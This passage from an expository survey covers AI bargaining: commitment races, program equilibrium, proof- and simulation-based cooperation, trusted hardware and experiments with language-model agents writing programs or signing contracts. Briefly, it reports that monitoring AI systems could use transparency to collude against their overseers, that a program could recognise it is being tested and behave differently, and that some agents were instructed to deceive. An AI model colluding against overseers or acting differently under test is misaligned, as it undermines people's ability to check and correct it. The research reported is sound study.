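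### A demand for 60 hours

Suppose A and B can each lock in a demand for 60 of the 100 hours of machine time. If only A does, B finds out and takes the remaining 40, because it would otherwise get only 20. The table gives A's hours first.

| | B waits | B locks in 60 |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| **A locks in 60** | 60, 40 | 20, 20 |

If A thinks B will commit with probability p, A can expect 60 − 40p hours from committing and 50 − 10p from waiting. Committing is better when p is below one third. If each agent commits with probability one third, neither can gain by changing its behaviour. They then reach an impasse one time in nine and average about 46.7 hours each. There are also two equilibria in which one agent commits and the other waits.

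Larger demands make an impasse more likely. For a demand of d hours, between 50 and 80, the balance point is (d − 50)/30. At 70 hours it is two thirds, and the chance of an impasse is four in nine. At 80 hours, an agent that gives way gets only its no-deal outcome, so it has nothing to lose by committing as well. Ellingsen and Miettinen's argument suggests that an agent free to choose its demand would prefer 80 to 60, so the scenario assumes that something keeps demands moderate, perhaps the fear that the other side will refuse a larger one.

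In Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, both commitments held with probability q². Here a commitment always holds once made, and the risk of impasse depends on what each agent believes about the other. That risk is one in nine only if those beliefs are correct. If each agent thinks there is only a one-in-five chance that the other will commit, locking in seems worth 52 hours and waiting 48, so both commit and an impasse is certain.

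The risk of a collision also depends on how long verification takes. Suppose each system locks in its demand at a random moment in a ten-day period, unless it has already verified a demand from the other. If verification takes a day, the demands collide 19 percent of the time. If it takes an hour, they collide less than 1 percent of the time. Faster verification removes most of the waste, though the first to commit still gets 60 hours.

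DiGiovanni doubts that it would be enough to make the demand revocable, so that A asks for 60 hours unless it finds that B has made an incompatible commitment. His reason is that each system may expect the other to exploit a demand that it knows to be revocable. The machine-time example supports him. Suppose two revocable demands lead to an equal split, while a system with a revocable demand gives way to one with a locked demand. If B's demand is revocable, A gets 50 hours with a revocable demand and 60 with a locked one. If B's demand is locked, A gets 40 hours with a revocable demand and 20 with a locked one. These are the same payoffs as in the table, with the revocable demand in place of waiting, so A still does better on average by locking in if the chance that B will do so is below one third.

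### Why an agent would hurry

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, gave a general account of this danger, which others had discussed since 2009. His argument concerns consequentialists, which he defines narrowly as agents that choose actions entirely by their expected consequences, regardless of how their present options came about. If B has locked in 60 hours, a consequentialist A takes the remaining 40, even if B committed in order to exploit A. An agent that refuses on principle to reward such tactics is not a consequentialist in this sense, however much it otherwise cares about outcomes.

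Kokotajlo describes consequentialists as both bullies and cowards. They make threats when the victim might give in without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats themselves. Concern for reputation usually restrains them. A consequentialist won't give a schoolyard bully its lunch money, for example, if that would invite more bullying. When the stakes are high enough, or reputation matters little enough, each does best by committing before the others do.

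Here, "before" means before an agent learns of the other's commitment, not earlier in clock time. If B locks in a demand on Monday and A locks one in on Tuesday without knowing about B's, B gains nothing by committing earlier.

Learning about the other side can therefore be a disadvantage. Suppose A will insist on 50 hours unless it learns that B has locked in a higher demand. If B knows that A will check, B locks in 60, and A gives way and gets 40. If B knows that A cannot check, locking in 60 would leave B with 20, so B does better to accept an equal split. A gets ten hours less when it can check. Free information can't hurt an agent deciding alone, because the agent can always ignore it, but it can hurt an agent that is bargaining, because the other side may expect the agent to respond to the information and act on that expectation.

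Even thinking about the other side carries this risk for an AI system, because accurately predicting a commitment has the same effect as observing it. Kokotajlo compares the situation to the centipede game, in which two players take turns and the total prize grows until one of them ends the game. Both sides would gain if both kept learning before they committed, but each gains by committing slightly before the other.

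Kokotajlo argues that even an advanced AI system could make a disastrous commitment, because the pressure to commit early acts on it before it has had time to become wise. He imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution would give. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the largest gain it could hope for. Many years later the two systems meet, and their commitments lock them into all-out war.

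The two rules agree in the original machine-time example, but they differ if B has no use for more than 50 hours. The Nash solution is still 50 hours each. A could gain at most 60 hours over its no-deal outcome, while B could gain at most 30. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, A should therefore gain twice as much as B, which gives A 60 hours and B 40. If A has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and B to the Nash solution, A will accept no less than 60 hours and B no less than 50. Each regards its own claim as fair, but the claims are incompatible, so they make no deal and get 20 hours each.

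People rarely end up in fights of this kind, but Kokotajlo doesn't find that very reassuring. People can seldom make lifelong commitments at will, whereas an AI system might do so by altering its code, and might more easily convince others that it had. Some AI systems may also be harder to retaliate against and less restrained by reputation. He recalls a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and who luckily for everyone couldn't bind herself to do it. He presents the argument tentatively and writes that he isn't certain the problem is a big one.

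### The phase before bargaining

DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) describes more of an agent's options than Kokotajlo's account, which covers little besides committing and waiting. In the model, two AI agents, Alice and Bob, dispute a resource. Each eventually settles on a *program*, a bargaining procedure that can take into account information about the other's program. The model divides their interaction at time T, the first moment when each knows which single program the other has committed to.

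After T, the agents bargain. Each credibly reports its demand and what it will do if bargaining fails, such as leaving the resource alone or starting a conflict. If the demands are compatible, the agents divide the resource accordingly. If they lock in incompatible demands, each takes the action it reported.

A program can make its demand depend on the other agent's program. In DiGiovanni's example, Alice's program demands everything if she can prove that Bob's program would eventually accept. Otherwise, it accepts no less than half and fights if they disagree. How such programs respond to each other matters a lot, but much of the outcome may depend on what the agents do before T.

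In this earlier phase, an agent can make what DiGiovanni calls partial commitments, which constrain its eventual program without fully specifying it. It might hand its remaining decisions to a successor, adopt a particular theory of rational choice, or write a norm of impartial bargaining into a specification that others can audit. Partial commitments let an agent secure some influence early and leave the details until it has learned more or can make more sophisticated commitments. In the machine-time example, A could commit to never accepting less than 40 hours and decide later how much more to ask for.

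An agent can also open or close the channels through which it learns of the other's commitments. Suppose A wants to make a conditional commitment, accepting 50 hours only if B asks for no more than 50, but cannot yet make it credible. In the meantime, B might lock in 60, but only if it expects A to find out and give way. A can therefore close its channel, show B that it has done so, and reopen it once its own commitment is in place. If this works, B has no reason to lock in 60, and both get 50. But B can also close its channel and lock in 60. Neither agent then learns of the other's commitment in time, and they get 20 hours each.

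Everything else an agent does before T counts as preparation, including thinking through strategies and developing new ways to commit or to control information. Its abilities may change during this phase, so an agent that can make only crude commitments today has a reason to wait for better ones, but by waiting it risks letting the other side commit first.

Most of the models in the previous section solve for an equilibrium, but DiGiovanni does not assume that the agents will reach one. They choose their commitments before they know each other's, and their expectations may be inaccurate. The two agents that each put the chance of a commitment at one in five respond sensibly to their beliefs, but those beliefs are false, and by the time either finds out, it can no longer revise its demand. Repeated play might correct such errors, but two systems that make irrevocable commitments may have only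 one chance.

The model also shows that an impasse can occur without either of the causes that Powell recognised. DiGiovanni assumes that there is no private information in Fearon's sense and that every commitment is fully credible, so the agents do not face the inability to bind themselves that led to Powell's wars. Alice and Bob can still fail to agree because they can bind themselves too soon, before either knows what the other will commit to.

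DiGiovanni's model is qualitative and doesn't predict how often conflict will occur. It includes only two agents, which leaves out reputation, and it doesn't represent the choices of the agents' developers. Both omissions could matter, since a system may have less reason to rush to commit first if it expects to bargain with many others or if its developers have trained it to cooperate.

### Refusing to reward a commitment

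An agent can make a race to commit first unprofitable by sometimes refusing a demand it considers unfair. Suppose B locks in a demand for 60 hours and gets 20 if A refuses. If A accepts with a probability of just under three quarters, B averages slightly less than the 50 hours it would get by asking for half (at exactly three quarters, 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 20 = 50). If B demands 80 hours, A has to accept with a probability of just under one half to have the same effect.

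Refusing leaves A worse off whenever B has committed anyway. Against a locked demand for 60 hours, A averages about 35, instead of the 40 it could have by always giving way. The policy benefits A only if it discourages enough agents from committing. A commenter on *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, argues that refusal punishes the earlier decision to be unfair. On this view, an agent gains nothing by making itself as unresponsive as a rock, because others will punish that decision by refusing its demand.

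This reply does not contradict Kokotajlo, since an agent that refuses 40 hours when the alternative is 20 is not a consequentialist in his sense. The reply implies that a well-designed agent would not be a consequentialist in that sense, which is plausible. But A would take the 40 hours if it followed the textbook rule of choosing the best response to whatever the other side has done, and developers could easily build systems that follow this rule.

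Refusing unfair demands also requires a standard of fairness, and the two sides may have different ones. When B can use only 50 hours, A may lock in 60 as its fair share while B regards 50 as fair. If B then accepts with probability three quarters, they fail to agree one time in four, which is far better than the certain impasse between two rigid commitments but still a substantial loss. DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), sees no strong reason to expect AI systems to settle on procedures similar enough to make their demands compatible. An aggressive agent may also have resolved in advance to ignore refusals, for the same reason that A resolved to ignore threats.

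### Updateless agents

Some decision theorists think a better theory of rational choice would make early commitments unnecessary. An agent that follows *updateless decision theory* acts on the policy that was best according to its initial beliefs, even after it learns which situation it is in. If the best policy included refusing 40 hours, because this would deter most agents from demanding 60, an updateless A refuses when it faces that demand, without needing a separate commitment device. DiGiovanni sets aside whether this really avoids commitment and treats the resolution to decide this way as a commitment in itself.

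The outcome then depends on the agents' initial beliefs. Suppose A believes that nine out of ten agents will lock in 60 hours if they expect A to give way, but will give way if they expect A to insist, and that the tenth will lock in 60 whatever A does. A policy of giving way gets A 40 hours in every case. A policy of insisting on 60 gets 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 20 = 56 hours on average, so A insists. If B has the same beliefs, B insists too, and both get 20. Seeing B's demand doesn't change A's mind, because an updateless agent has already decided what to do in that case.

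An updateless agent can plan for every contingency it has thought of, so it can avoid the crudest mistakes. But DiGiovanni argues that it still has a reason to limit how much its decisions depend on the other agent's, and if both agents do this, their demands can be incompatible. Kokotajlo considers becoming updateless equivalent to making many commitments at once. He once resolved to be updateless himself, and is now glad he had no way to bind himself to it.

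*Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) proposes a partial remedy for agents that commit before they have thought of every possibility. When such an agent learns of a possibility it had never thought of, it revises its initial beliefs to include it and reconsiders its plan. A system that committed to the Nash solution without knowing of any other standard could reconsider after learning of the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. The remedy helps less with the two agents that insist on 60 hours, because each had already thought of an opponent that would not give way and considered it unlikely.

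### Whether a superintelligence could avoid the race

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* first appeared with a more confident argument. It is mainly about superintelligences in distant parts of the universe that influence each other only through simulation, but its central point applies more widely. Another agent's commitment affects an agent only once the agent looks at it, so the agent can think for as long as it likes before making its own commitment, provided it doesn't look first. Without time pressure, both sides should choose carefully and make demands that nearly match.

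If the demands overlap slightly, graduated punishment is meant to keep the loss small. In the post's example, both sides claim 51 percent of a pie. Each destroys anything the other has above 49 percent, plus a further half point for every point by which its own final share falls short of 51. Both end up with 47 percent. The additional punishment is meant to discourage an agent from claiming 70 percent on the chance that the other will ask for only 30.

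The rule is much harsher when the demands overlap by more. If both sides claim d percent and apply the same rule, each ends up with 200 − 3d percent, so each extra point they both claim reduces each side's share by three points. If both claim 60 percent, each gets 20 percent, which in the machine-time example is the 20 hours each agent would have had without a deal. Graduated punishment therefore protects agents that already roughly agree about what is fair, but it does not help the two systems in DiGiovanni's scenario.

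In an update of 13 April 2025, the post's author gave the solution a 75 percent chance of working. The doubt was whether each side could think clearly about its commitment without accidentally imagining the other accurately enough to be influenced. Three days later, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception to its commitment and give way to any opponent that had bound itself to an ultimatum before it could know of the exception. Against such an opponent, A would get 40 hours instead of 20, and the exception would not encourage anyone to issue ultimatums, because it excludes those who knew about it. But if many agents reason like this, those that bind themselves blindly do best, and agents again have a reason to race to commit first. The author now claims only that the scheme might stop a small overlap from escalating into disaster.

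DiGiovanni also expects capable agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, though he finds the usual arguments overconfident. His agenda focuses on earlier, less careful systems and the people directing them. Either may make crude commitments that rule out safe Pareto improvements, which are changes in how agents bargain that leave all of them at least as well off. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current models endorse irreversible commitments without considering such alternatives.

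## Programs that read each other's source code

When two agents commit to demands at the same time, the demands can be incompatible because neither agent can respond to the other. They could respond if each handed its decision to a computer program that could read the other program's code before acting. Both sides would still commit at the same time, but each program's action could depend on what the other side had committed to.

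Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, introduced the idea with two programmers who each decide whether to open some private disk space for public use. This is another prisoner's dilemma, with opening the space as cooperation and keeping it closed as defection. With a common choice of payoffs (A's first), it looks like this:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
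| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the programmers choose directly, both defect, because defecting gives each a better result whatever the other does, and they get 1 each. Both would prefer the 3 each they would get if both cooperated, but neither can credibly promise to cooperate.

Now suppose they submit programs instead, and both submit one that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. The two texts match, so both programs cooperate and each programmer gets 3. If A submits anything else, B's program defects and A gets 1 at best. Neither programmer can gain by submitting a different program, so the pair is a *program equilibrium*. The programmers meet only once, so fear of retaliation doesn't explain the cooperation. Two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium, so reading code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

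Conditional commitments can easily contradict each other. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, imagine two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both promises. The paper avoids such contradictions by making each commitment depend on the other commitment itself rather than on the resulting action. Tennenholtz's program does this because it compares the two programs' texts without predicting what the other program will do.

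This also makes the program fragile. If B's programmer renames a variable or adds a comment, the programs still follow the same rule, but their texts differ, so both defect and each programmer gets 1 instead of 3. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that someone from a different community might well write a slightly different version.

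### Proof and simulation

A more robust program would cooperate with any program that cooperates with it, however the other's code is written. One approach is to search for a proof that the other program will cooperate. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) analyse DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", which searches all proofs up to a fixed length and cooperates only if it finds one. If the proof system proves only true statements, DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

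The outcome is less obvious when DupocBot meets a copy of itself. Each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other does, which seems to require an endless chain of proofs. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 makes that chain unnecessary. Suppose we can prove that if a statement X has a proof, then X is true. Löb showed that X then has a proof.

Let X be the statement that both copies cooperate. If X had a proof, both copies would find it and cooperate, so X would be true. This reasoning proves that X is true if it has a proof, so by Löb's theorem X does have a proof, and both copies cooperate. The argument still works when the length of proofs is limited, if the limit is high enough.

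The default action matters a great deal in such programs. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DupocBot's code produces CupodBot, so by Löb's argument two copies of CupodBot defect against each other. Duclaux and colleagues used the same symmetry to solve the open problem of what happens when the two programs meet. In their proof system, the two must act in opposite ways, and since no program can exploit DupocBot, it defects and CupodBot cooperates. With the payoffs above, DupocBot gets 5 and CupodBot gets 0.

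Proof search is of little use if the other program is a large neural network, because it may be impossible to prove anything about what the network will do. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a simpler program that cooperates unconditionally with a small probability, say 5 percent. Otherwise it simulates the other program and copies what that program does in the simulation.

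If the program always simulated its opponent, two copies would simulate each other forever. If each run instead has a 5 percent chance of cooperating without simulating, the chain contains 20 runs on average, including the original. The last run cooperates, the run that simulated it copies this, and so on back to the original. Against this program, one that always defects gets 5 in 5 percent of cases and 1 in the rest, an average of 1.2, compared with 3 for cooperating. A program also can't cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game, because it can't tell which one it is in.

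With three players, each program has two others to simulate. Each run starts 1.9 new runs on average, so the process may never finish. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how many levels deep the simulations go. They prove that without a shared source of randomness, simulation cannot support every outcome that comparing texts can.

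### The commitment folk theorem

Kalai and colleagues proved that, in any game with two players and finitely many actions, conditional commitments can support every outcome, including lotteries over outcomes, that gives both players at least their *min–max payoffs*. A player's min–max payoff is the lowest payoff its opponent can hold it to when the player responds as well as it can. Economists call such results folk theorems, after a similar, older result about players who meet repeatedly.

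For any outcome that meets the condition, the proof gives each player a commitment device that plays its part in that outcome if the other player has chosen the matching device, and otherwise holds the other player to its min–max payoff. A player who switches to another device gets at most its min–max payoff, so it can't gain by switching. No equilibrium can give a player less than its min–max payoff, because a player can also decline to commit, and the other player's device can't react to the action that player then takes.

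The full proof is difficult mostly because it has to deal with chance. In one example, two players can each fight or give way. If only one fights, the fighter gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both fight, each gets 2. The players can average 5 each only by drawing lots to decide who gives way, but neither might trust the other to draw them.

The solution is a lottery that the players control jointly. Each player picks 0 or 1 along with its device. Player 1 fights if the numbers match, and player 2 fights if they differ. As long as one player picks at random, the other can't shift the odds. Some punishments work only if they are unpredictable. A player therefore has to choose between them at random when it selects its device, and the other player's device must not be able to exploit that choice.

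The two agents with sixty-hour jobs could use such a lottery. The loser of a coin toss had no reason to accept the result, but if the agents submit programs that run the toss and carry out the result, the loser cannot back out afterward.

### Many possible divisions

To apply the theorem to the 100 hours of machine time, suppose that A and B each submit a program that demands a number of hours. If the demands total 100 or less, each agent gets what it demanded. Otherwise each gets 20. A can secure 20 hours by demanding 20, and B can limit A to 20 by demanding 80, so the min–max payoff is the same as the no-deal outcome.

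Every division that gives each agent at least 20 hours can therefore be an equilibrium. To support a split of 65 to 35, A's program demands 65 hours if B has submitted the matching program, and 80 otherwise. B's program demands 35 hours if A has submitted the matching program, and 80 otherwise. An agent that submits anything else gets at most 20.

Conditional programs add less to a simple division than they seem to. Unconditional demands of 65 and 35 are already an equilibrium, since either agent would lose by asking for more or for less. Conditional programs also create wasteful equilibria, such as 45 hours each with ten left idle, because they can punish an agent for claiming the idle hours. They are more useful where one side would later gain by breaking the deal. In the two-week example based on Powell's work, B broke off talks because nobody could hold A to 70 hours once A's position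 had improved. A program that bound A for both weeks would have made that deal possible.

The theorem doesn't determine which division the agents will choose. Suppose A submits the program for 60–40 in its own favour and B submits the one for an equal split. The programs don't match, so both demand 80 hours and each agent gets 20. Programs that predict each other's behaviour would not solve this, because A's program could still insist on 60 hours after predicting with certainty that B's will insist on 50. The agents need some fallback for incompatible programs, such as the renegotiation programs discussed later with surrogate goals.

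Program equilibrium also assumes that both agents submit their programs at the same time. If A can publish first, with a program that always demands 79 hours, B does best to submit one that takes the remaining 21. The agents then race to publish first instead of racing to commit first.

A mediator could help the agents choose. *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* (Madmon and Tennenholtz) considers two parties whose negotiating agents must communicate in either free text or a structured format. If both use free text, the first party gets 5 and the second gets 3. If both use the structured format, the payoffs are reversed. If the formats differ, each loses 2. The game has an equilibrium in which both choose at random and average about 0.9 each. A mediator that tosses a coin and recommends the same format to both raises the average to 4. Neither party needs to bind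 itself to the recommendation, because a party that ignores it while the other follows it loses 2.

A mediator could recommend a division of machine time in the same way, but A and B would first have to agree on the mediator or on the odds it uses. In a prisoner's dilemma, the choice is easier because mutual cooperation is the obvious target. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations made up of eight programs, in which high-scoring programs became more common. Every population they started at random ended in full cooperation, although mutual defection was also an equilibrium.

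### Secrets and conditional disclosure

In the machine-time examples so far in this section, each agent knows the other's no-deal outcome. When A did not know whether B had a second machine and put the chance at one in four, its best choice was to demand 80 hours and risk an impasse, which gave it 65 on average.

Conditional commitments alone do not remove this problem. In *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment*, Forges (2013) extended the folk theorem to players with private information and found that the outcomes must be *incentive compatible*, meaning that no player can gain by misrepresenting its information. If A and B always share out all 100 hours, B must therefore get the same number of hours with or without a second machine, because otherwise it would claim to be in whichever position gave it more hours. B needs at least 40 hours when it has the machine, so A can get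 at most 60. A does better on average by demanding 80 and risking an impasse.

If B can prove that it has a second machine, the agents can do better. Their programs could give B 45 hours when it provides proof and 20 when it doesn't. A then averages 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 55 = 73.75 hours. B never does worse than its no-deal outcome and gets five hours more when it has the machine, so the impasse disappears. A B without the machine would like to claim the 45 hours, so this arrangement is not incentive compatible in Forges's sense, but it works because B cannot fake the proof.

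However, proving one fact may reveal others. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Di Giovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a country that could avoid a war by letting a rival's inspectors see how strong its army is. The inspectors would also discover which of two locations is its weak point. The rival would not attack on a guess, because it would lose more by attacking the wrong location than it would gain by attacking the right one, but it would attack if it knew which was weak. The strong country therefore keeps the inspectors out, the rival offers it too little, and they fight.

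Economists often expect players to reveal private information when they can prove it, because a strong player will show its strength and others will interpret silence as weakness. In this example, disclosure is too dangerous for the strong player.

Di Giovanni and Clifton solve this by making disclosure conditional as well. Each agent's device reveals that agent's private information only to agents that have submitted the agreed device, which also binds them not to exploit what they learn. If an agent submits a different device, the others still share information among themselves and use it to punish that agent. They keep their information from it because knowing more might help it avoid the punishment. Di Giovanni and Clifton prove that agents with such devices can reach any feasible outcome that gives each of them at least what it could expect under punishment, given what it privately knows,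 even if the outcome is not incentive compatible.

In theory, this removes private information, the first of Fearon's obstacles to a deal. But it requires agents that can prove exactly what they know, start with the same beliefs about the possible situations, and have settled on matching devices. Di Giovanni and Clifton treat the result as an upper limit on cooperation and say that current systems lack the abilities it requires.

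### Checking the program that runs

Real agents would have to read each other's programs and know that those are the programs that will act. In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä notes that early discussions of AI safety often assumed that advanced systems would have elegant designs that other systems could read. Current methods instead produce large networks that may be as opaque as brains. Access to a network's weights is not enough to understand it. Researchers have mapped the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* but still do not understand most of its behaviour.

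Some of the constructions require less understanding of the other program than others. Anyone can check whether two files are identical, and simulation requires only a working copy of the other system. Proof search is much harder to apply to a neural network. An agent could avoid this difficulty by writing a short program in ordinary code and binding itself to whatever that program does.

Special hardware can help show which program is running. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, describe trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that shield code and data even from the computer's operating system. The hardware can provide cryptographic proof that a particular program, or a model with a particular digital fingerprint, is running inside. On one recent generation of Nvidia chips, the protection reduces performance by no more than about 7 percent. But researchers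 have extracted secrets from such environments by observing timing and memory use.

This proof establishes which program is running but not how it will behave. It therefore suits Tennenholtz's original program, which only has to check whether the other program is identical. It also doesn't cover what happens outside the protected area. Leskelä warns that an agent could secretly change something in its environment before it opens itself to inspection, for example by instructing another agent to break the deal.

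Protected hardware could also make disclosure safer. Schlegel and Sun propose that agents examine secret information on this hardware and delete it if they don't reach a deal. B could let a protected program inspect its systems and report only whether B has a second machine, whereas human inspectors could not credibly promise to forget a weak point they found.

If agents cannot inspect each other, they might rely on a third party. Leskelä considers an arbitrator with far more computing power than any of the agents. The agents would build it together so that none of them could bias it, and it would judge whether their commitments were genuine. However, it might take more resources than the additional deals were worth. Agents could also use chains of trust. If A and C cannot assess each other but both trust B, they can verify their agreement through B.

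Duclaux and colleagues prove that learning only part of what another agent's program would do can be as bad as learning nothing. If each agent can always replace its program with one that acts differently but looks the same to the other agent, programs that do not randomise can support only outcomes that were already equilibria of the game without programs. In a prisoner's dilemma, both agents then defect. Testing a program on sample cases therefore offers little protection if the program can recognise that it is being tested.

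Duclaux and colleagues also simulated intermediate levels of transparency, at which each program received only a probability for each program it might be facing. More transparency led to more cooperation, with some exceptions at low levels of transparency. They warn that AI systems meant to check each other could use the same transparency to collude against the people overseeing them.

### Programs written by language models

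*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tests whether language models can read and write programs for such games. In the reading test, models saw the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time when the strategies' names were hidden and 84 percent when all the names in the code were scrambled. These predictions are easier than the ones program equilibrium requires, because the opponent never reacts.

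In the main experiment, pairs of agents running on the model Kimi K2 wrote Python programs that could read each other's code. The programs played a match of ten rounds, then the agents saw the results and their opponent's code and wrote new programs for the next match. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner carried out ten runs per experiment, each with ten matches. They used two games, the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs given above and the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid collecting coins and hurt their opponent by taking coins of its colour.

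Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave the agents one of three instructions: to maximise their own score, to do so without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, or to use deception where it helped. All three types generally did best against the cooperative agents, which lost only a moderate number of points to the others. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often, as judged by another language model, but did not score much better than them.

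They then used the average scores to calculate which types would spread if successful agents became more common. In the Coin Game, the agents that simply maximised their score displaced the other two types. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones.

The programs read each other's code most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents turned to simple programs similar to tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. The agents still adapted to each other, but mainly by rewriting their programs between matches. The judge classified only 9.9 percent of the later programs as unrelated to the opponent's previous program.

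The experiment is therefore better evidence that language models can write competent strategies than that they can reach Tennenholtz's program equilibrium. Over ten rounds, a program can punish defection without reading its opponent's code, whereas Tennenholtz's players meet only once. The models had probably also seen tit-for-tat in their training data. Because mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma gives both players the same payoff, the agents never had to agree on how to divide the gains.

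Language models might also make proof-based programs more practical. Models from Anthropic's Claude family wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of code that Duclaux and colleagues used to verify their results in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. The computer checks every step, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote the proof. An agent could use the same method to prove that its own program will cooperate, and the other side would only have to check the proof. For now, this is more realistic for short, purpose-written programs than for the neural networks that write them.

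## Agents that can sign contracts

Two agents that cannot read each other's code can still rely on a promise if something outside them enforces it, as courts do for people. This requires fewer abilities than program equilibrium, so researchers can already test it on language models and on programs that learn by trial and error.

### Propose, commit, act

In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) trained agents by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions and learns to favour those that earn more reward. Each agent had its own reward. In every round, each agent proposed an action, saw the others' proposals, and decided whether to commit to the joint plan. If all of them committed, the system carried out the plan. Otherwise, each agent was free to choose any action.

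Zhu and colleagues prove that adding these stages to a prisoner's dilemma makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium. Suppose each agent proposes to cooperate, commits only if the other has proposed the same, and defects if there is no joint commitment. With the payoffs used earlier for Tennenholtz's programs, both get 3. If A instead proposes to defect, or proposes to cooperate but then doesn't commit, there is no joint commitment, so B defects and A gets at most 1. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because an agent gains nothing by proposing cooperation to one that will never commit.

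This arrangement is a conditional commitment, but A only needs to know what action B proposes and that the system will enforce it. A doesn't need to know how B would respond to other offers. The commitments also can't contradict each other, because agents that disagree act separately.

During training, each agent considers how its proposal affects the chance that the others will commit. An agent that keeps proposing to defect learns that the others refuse. Zhu and colleagues also tested a version that penalises an agent for proposing a plan that would leave any agent worse off than acting separately. Agents can still refuse any plan in this version, but its results are weaker evidence about purely self-interested agents because the penalty makes agents consider the others' interests when they propose a plan.

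In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents learned to propose cooperation and commit to it almost every time, and to defect whenever there was no joint commitment. They also learned to accept plans in which they would defect while the other agent cooperated, and to refuse the reverse, so they evidently did not value cooperation for its own sake. Agents that learned separately, with no way to commit, soon settled on mutual defection.

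A harder test used a game in which each agent either yields or insists. If only one yields, it loses 1 point and the other gains 2. Otherwise both get nothing. Insisting is better whatever the other does, and no agreement about a single round benefits both. But if they take turns, each gains a point every two rounds, or 8 points over the 16 rounds of the experiment. When Zhu and colleagues let the agents commit to several rounds at once, the agents learned to alternate. As with the agents with sixty-hour jobs, the agreement had to be binding because the one that gains first has no reason to yield when its turn comes.

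The method also worked with more agents. With the penalty on harmful proposals in place, groups of two, three, five and ten accepted more than 99 percent of joint proposals in a game where each agent could contribute to a shared pot or keep its money. Miettinen and Vanberg's work on unanimity might lead us to expect less agreement, since a single refusal could block a plan. Unlike the parties in their model, however, these agents could not bind themselves to a minimum share before anyone made a proposal. Most of the games also had an obvious agreement that treated everyone alike, so the agents seldom had to decide how to divide a surplus.

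### Contracts that use payments

Contracts can also change agents' rewards instead of fixing their actions. In a 2024 journal article, Haupt and colleagues describe *formal contracts*, in which learning agents voluntarily agree to binding transfers of reward. When Zhu and colleagues tried this method on the prisoner's dilemma for comparison, the agents failed to find a contract that both would accept, and defected. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the lack of hand-designed contract terms, so the result doesn't show how well the method works when people specify suitable terms in advance.

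In *Get It Cooperating*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2024) gave contracts of the same kind to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4. The researchers fixed the form of the contract and the agents chose the size of the payment. In one example, a player earns $20 by keeping an agreement and $30 by breaking it. A $15 penalty reduces what the player earns by breaking it to $15, so the player earns more by keeping it.

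With contracts, total rewards tripled in the prisoner's dilemma and rose by 40 percent in a game where players contribute to a shared pot. In Harvest, where apples grow back faster if players leave others nearby, rewards rose by about a third and the apples lasted 18 rounds on average instead of 13. These figures come from only five or ten runs per game. Giving the agents more freedom to design their contracts made their results worse, because they had more to consider than they could handle.

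Some agents also signed contracts that hurt them. *FRP-38*, a summary of the project by Flashbots, a blockchain research organisation that took part in it, reports that GPT-4 agents in Harvest sometimes agreed to penalties for picking nearby apples, then picked those apples and paid the penalties. GPT-3 and Claude agents rarely did this because they turned down contracts more often.

Later studies tested contracts in richer settings. *CoopEval* (2026) tests four families of mechanisms for sustaining cooperation, using six language models and four social dilemmas, whereas earlier experiments usually tested a single mechanism in one or two games. In two other studies from 2026, language models negotiated the terms of their own contracts.

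### A board game with breakable promises

Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, built a two-player game called CT-Bench. The players, Red and Blue, start in one corner of a four-by-four board and try to reach the opposite corner. To enter a square, a player must give up a chip of that square's colour. Red starts with 14 red chips and Blue with 14 blue ones, and each also has two green chips for the neutral corner squares.

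A player that reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left, and one that does not gets nothing. The shortest route takes six moves, so a player that spends chips only on its own moves can keep ten and score 70. Together, the two players can score at most 140, and Wyse and colleagues call the fraction of this total that the players achieve the *normalised joint reward*.

The 80 boards fall into three groups:

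- On 20 independent boards, each player can finish without help.
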